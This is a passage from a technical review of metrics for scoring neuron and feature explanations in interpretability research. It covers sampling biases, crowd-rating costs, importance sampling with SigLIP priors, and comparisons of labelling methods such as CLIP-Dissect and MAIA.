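Several results in earlier sections use scores of this kind. Bau and colleagues used balanced accuracy for their airplane unit, and Gale and colleagues used informedness, which is twice the balanced accuracy minus one. The Mann-Whitney test that Dalal and colleagues applied to their labels compares the same pairs of images as the ROC area. None of these would reliably reject a label that is too narrow if the concept is rare.

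If the ROC area uses the concept to predict firing, it has the opposite weakness and fails to detect labels that are too broad. For language-model features, researchers often choose equal numbers of firing and non-firing texts, as in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. Balancing the set changes how much each error counts, but it cannot reveal errors missing from the sample, so the hard negatives from the previous section are still needed.

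### Top inputs plus random inputs

The same problem affects correlation when researchers calculate it on a neuron's top-activating inputs and a few random ones. The previous section gave an example with the years 2000 and 2001. Oikarinen and colleagues tested this kind of sampling in general, using 25 inputs from the top 0.2% and 25 random ones. Correlation passes both tests when calculated on all inputs, but on these 50 it no longer reliably rejects labels that are too broad.

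The simulated neurons show why. Extra labels fall on random inputs, so they rarely appear among the top 25. If the concept has a base rate of *b*, the chance that at least one of the 25 random inputs has an extra label is:

1 − (1 − *b*)²⁵

| Base rate | Chance of sampling an extra label | Simulated neurons where the score fell |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 93% | 92.8% |
| 1 in 100 | 22% | 22.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.5% | 2.7% |

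The two columns are almost the same, so the score seems to fail because the sample lacks the evidence. Adding more top-activating inputs would not help.

Researchers still sample this way. In *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), a study of features learned jointly from several sets of activations, GPT-4o judges each explanation on 10 top-activating tokens and 15 random ones. The researchers count true and false positives and true and false negatives, but these counts describe this mixture of tokens rather than ordinary text.

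The way researchers cut and mark the sampled texts can also reveal the answer. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) examines "fuzzing", in which a language model sees a text with some tokens marked and judges whether the marks fit the explanation. On Neuronpedia, a public website of features, the stored texts that activate a feature are 17 tokens long and centred on the strongest activation, so the middle token is marked, which it almost never is in the other texts. A judge could therefore do well by checking the middle token and ignoring the explanation.

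The researchers also scored explanations by using them to predict activations on texts cut at random positions. The predictions had an average correlation with the actual activations of 0.331 for real explanations and 0.013 for explanations shuffled between features. Shuffling is a useful further check because a scorer that uses the explanation should do much worse with the wrong one. The researchers did not show that the position cue changes which features rank highest.

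### Images generated from the label

Some researchers test a label by generating pictures of the concept it names and comparing the neuron's response to them with its response to ordinary photographs. They count the generated pictures as targets and all the photographs as non-targets, so for the label "dog", they wrongly treat any photograph that shows a dog as a non-target.

The missing-labels test makes this same change on purpose. A score that passes that test, such as F1, would penalise a correct label for every unmarked dog. Researchers therefore tend to use the ROC area or the difference in average activation, which barely change when labels are missing. For the same reason, these scores barely change when the label is too narrow. If a neuron responds to all dogs, generated poodles will activate it, and the ordinary photographs will contain too few dogs to lower the score of "poodle"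 by much.

Oikarinen and colleagues suggest either having another model check every image for the concept, or measuring recall on generated images and precision on real ones. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* takes a similar approach and reports three scores. Two, the average activation and the area under the ROC curve, use generated images. The third is the correlation between the neuron's activations and a model's estimates of the concept.

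### Neurons whose concepts are known

The two sanity checks can rule out a score but cannot show that it is good. To compare scores more directly, Oikarinen and colleagues used neurons whose correct label is known, such as the output neuron for one class. They scored every pairing of a neuron with a candidate label and measured how consistently the correct pairings scored above the incorrect ones. Their measure, the area under the precision-recall curve over all pairings, is 1 for a perfect ranking and near 0 for guessing.

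Averaged over ten setups, correlation scored highest at 0.88, while F1 and IoU each scored 0.81. Recall alone scored almost as high, at 0.80, partly because many candidate sets contain few labels that are too narrow. The researchers suggest that continuous scores do better because a threshold discards information and no single threshold suits every neuron.

Scores can depend heavily on the candidate labels. In one comparison, which used 1,000 output neurons of an image classifier and their 1,000 class names, almost every score was above 0.99, including precision. When the researchers added 400 neurons and labels for broader classes, precision fell to 0.08, while recall scored 0.86, F1 0.88 and correlation 0.94. The label "dog" is at least as precise as "poodle" for any neuron, because every poodle is a dog.

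Cosine similarity did nearly as well as correlation overall, but adding a constant to every activation can change it greatly. This is a serious flaw because the constant has no functional importance, since the next layer can cancel it out. When the researchers added 1 to every activation in a bird classifier's concept neurons, cosine similarity fell from 0.90 to 0.04, while the other scores did not change. They therefore recommend correlation. They also caution that output neurons may differ from the hidden neurons that researchers want to label.

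### The cost of labelling images that do not fire the neuron

To measure precision, people need to label only the images that make the neuron fire. To calculate the false-positive rate, they also need to know how many non-target images don't make it fire, and to measure recall, they need to find the target images that don't make it fire. To calculate correlation, they need concept labels for the whole collection.

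Checking one label for one neuron with three ratings for each of 50,000 images costs about $600 at the rates Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026) paid on Amazon Mechanical Turk for *Beyond Top Activations*. A random sample costs less but may contain no images that show the concept. If one image in 1,000 shows it, a sample of 180 has an 84% chance of containing none.

Rater errors make this worse. The researchers estimate that about 23% of individual ratings are wrong. With 50 targets among 50,000 images, one rater per image would correctly mark about 38 targets and wrongly mark about 11,500 other images. A majority vote among three raters would still wrongly mark about 6,700.

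### Importance sampling

The first part of their solution is to choose images that are likely to affect the result:

1. A cheap model called SigLIP, which scores how well a text fits an image, estimates whether each image shows the concept.
2. The researchers calculate how far each image's activation and its estimated concept value are from their averages, and multiply the two. Images with a large product, positive or negative, contribute most to the correlation.
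3. They draw 80% of the sample in proportion to the size of this product and 20% at random, so that every image has some chance of selection.
4. They weight each rating to correct for the uneven selection. An image that was 100 times as likely to enter the sample as under random selection gets a weight of one hundredth.

The weights are what separates this method from top-and-random sampling, which also favours strong activations but leaves the sample uncorrected.

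The second part combines the ratings with Bayes' rule instead of a majority vote. Suppose the concept has a prior probability of 5% and each rater is wrong 23% of the time. If two of three raters say the concept is present, its probability rises only to 15%. If all three do, it rises to 66%. A majority vote would treat the concept as certainly present in both cases. In another version, SigLIP's estimate for the image replaces the fixed 5% prior.

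Importance sampling reduced the number of images needed for a given accuracy by a factor of about 13, and Bayes' rule reduced the number of ratings per image by a factor of about 3. Together they cut the cost by a factor of about 40, so a study of 1,000 neuron-label pairs cost $2,160 instead of about $90,000. An earlier version, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), reported larger savings, with a factor of 30 from sampling and another factor of 5 from combining the ratings. It relied on a smaller validation study, with five neurons instead of ten, and a lower estimate of the raters' error rate, 13%.

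The savings depend on how well SigLIP recognises the concept. In a simulation with 180 images per neuron, the average error in the estimated correlation fell from 68% to 9% for concepts that SigLIP detected almost perfectly. For concepts it could hardly detect, the error was 27% with either sampling method.

A small number of human ratings may not be worth buying. In one comparison in *Beyond Top Activations*, SigLIP alone was about as accurate as SigLIP combined with 100 human ratings, or 800 human ratings without SigLIP. Ratings without SigLIP's prior were the most accurate option only above about 1,000 per neuron.

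### How current labelling methods rank

The researchers used the method to compare five ways of labelling neurons on 100 neurons from each of two ImageNet classifiers. The table gives the average correlation for each way of combining the ratings.

| Method | How it chooses a label | Fixed 5% prior | SigLIP prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | fits SigLIP's concept scores to the full range of activations | 0.114 | 0.213 |
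| CLIP-Dissect | matches CLIP's word scores to the activations | 0.098 | 0.146 |
| INVERT | chooses the class name with the largest ROC area | 0.081 | 0.132 |
| MAIA | a language-model agent inspects, generates and edits images | 0.072 | 0.112 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | language models describe the top-activating images | 0.085 | 0.104 |

Linear Explanations comes first in both columns, but its lead may be partly due to the scoring, because it chooses its labels with SigLIP and the scores in the last column are also partly based on SigLIP. With the fixed prior, its lead over CLIP-Dissect is not statistically significant in either classifier (p = 0.06 and 0.43).

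The two methods based on language models come last with the SigLIP prior. Oikarinen and colleagues attribute this partly to the methods' focus on top-activating images, which leads to labels too narrow to describe weaker activations. They think these methods might do better on sparse-autoencoder features.

Even the best average correlation, 0.21, means that the label accounts for only about 4% of the variation in a neuron's activation. Part of the shortfall comes from describing a neuron with a single concept. Linear Explanations can instead describe a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as three times "dog" plus twice "cat". When SigLIP alone did the scoring, allowing an average of 4.7 concepts per neuron instead of one raised the correlation from 0.24 to 0.38 for one classifier, and allowing an average of 1.8 raised it from 0.30 to 0.35 for the other.

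### What a single number hides

If a label covers only half of what a perfect detector responds to, precision is 0.5, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.67. If the label covers everything the detector responds to and as much again, precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is still 0.67. A researcher who wants to correct the label needs to know which case applies, since the first label should be broader and the second narrower.

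A user of the neuron also needs the separate figures. Someone who treats each firing as a detection needs to know the precision, and someone who takes silence as evidence that the concept is absent needs high recall. F1 weights the two rates equally, which may suit neither person. Nor can anyone work out from F1 how the neuron would perform at another base rate. With recall *r*, precision *p* and base rate *b*, the false-positive rate follows:

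*f* = *rb*(1 − *p*) ÷ (*p*(1 − *b*))

For the dog neuron this gives 20%, the rate in the original table. Bayes' rule then gives the precision for any other base rate. A combined score is more useful when a researcher needs a single ranking of many candidate labels for the same neuron on the same inputs.

F1 and IoU also ignore how strongly a neuron fires. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) tests this with 80 artificial features that respond strongly to one kind of text, moderately to a second and not at all to a third. For each feature, one explanation is correct and another swaps the strong and moderate cases. Scores based on whether a feature fires, including a version of fuzzing, ranked the correct explanation higher for at most 22 of the 80 features. A score that used coarse levels of activation did so for 67, and the paper's own score did so for all 80. Correlation uses the strength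 of each activation, but a yes-or-no concept label cannot describe differences in strength.

Combined scores and separate rates both miss errors that the test inputs do not contain, as the "stop" feature in the previous section showed. In an informal check for *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), researchers had language models turn some of the feature descriptions into exact text-matching rules, then compared the matches with the features' firings. About half of the descriptions had an F1 of at least 99.5%. The rest were too broad to varying degrees, so the features had high precision but missed some of the text that their descriptions covered.
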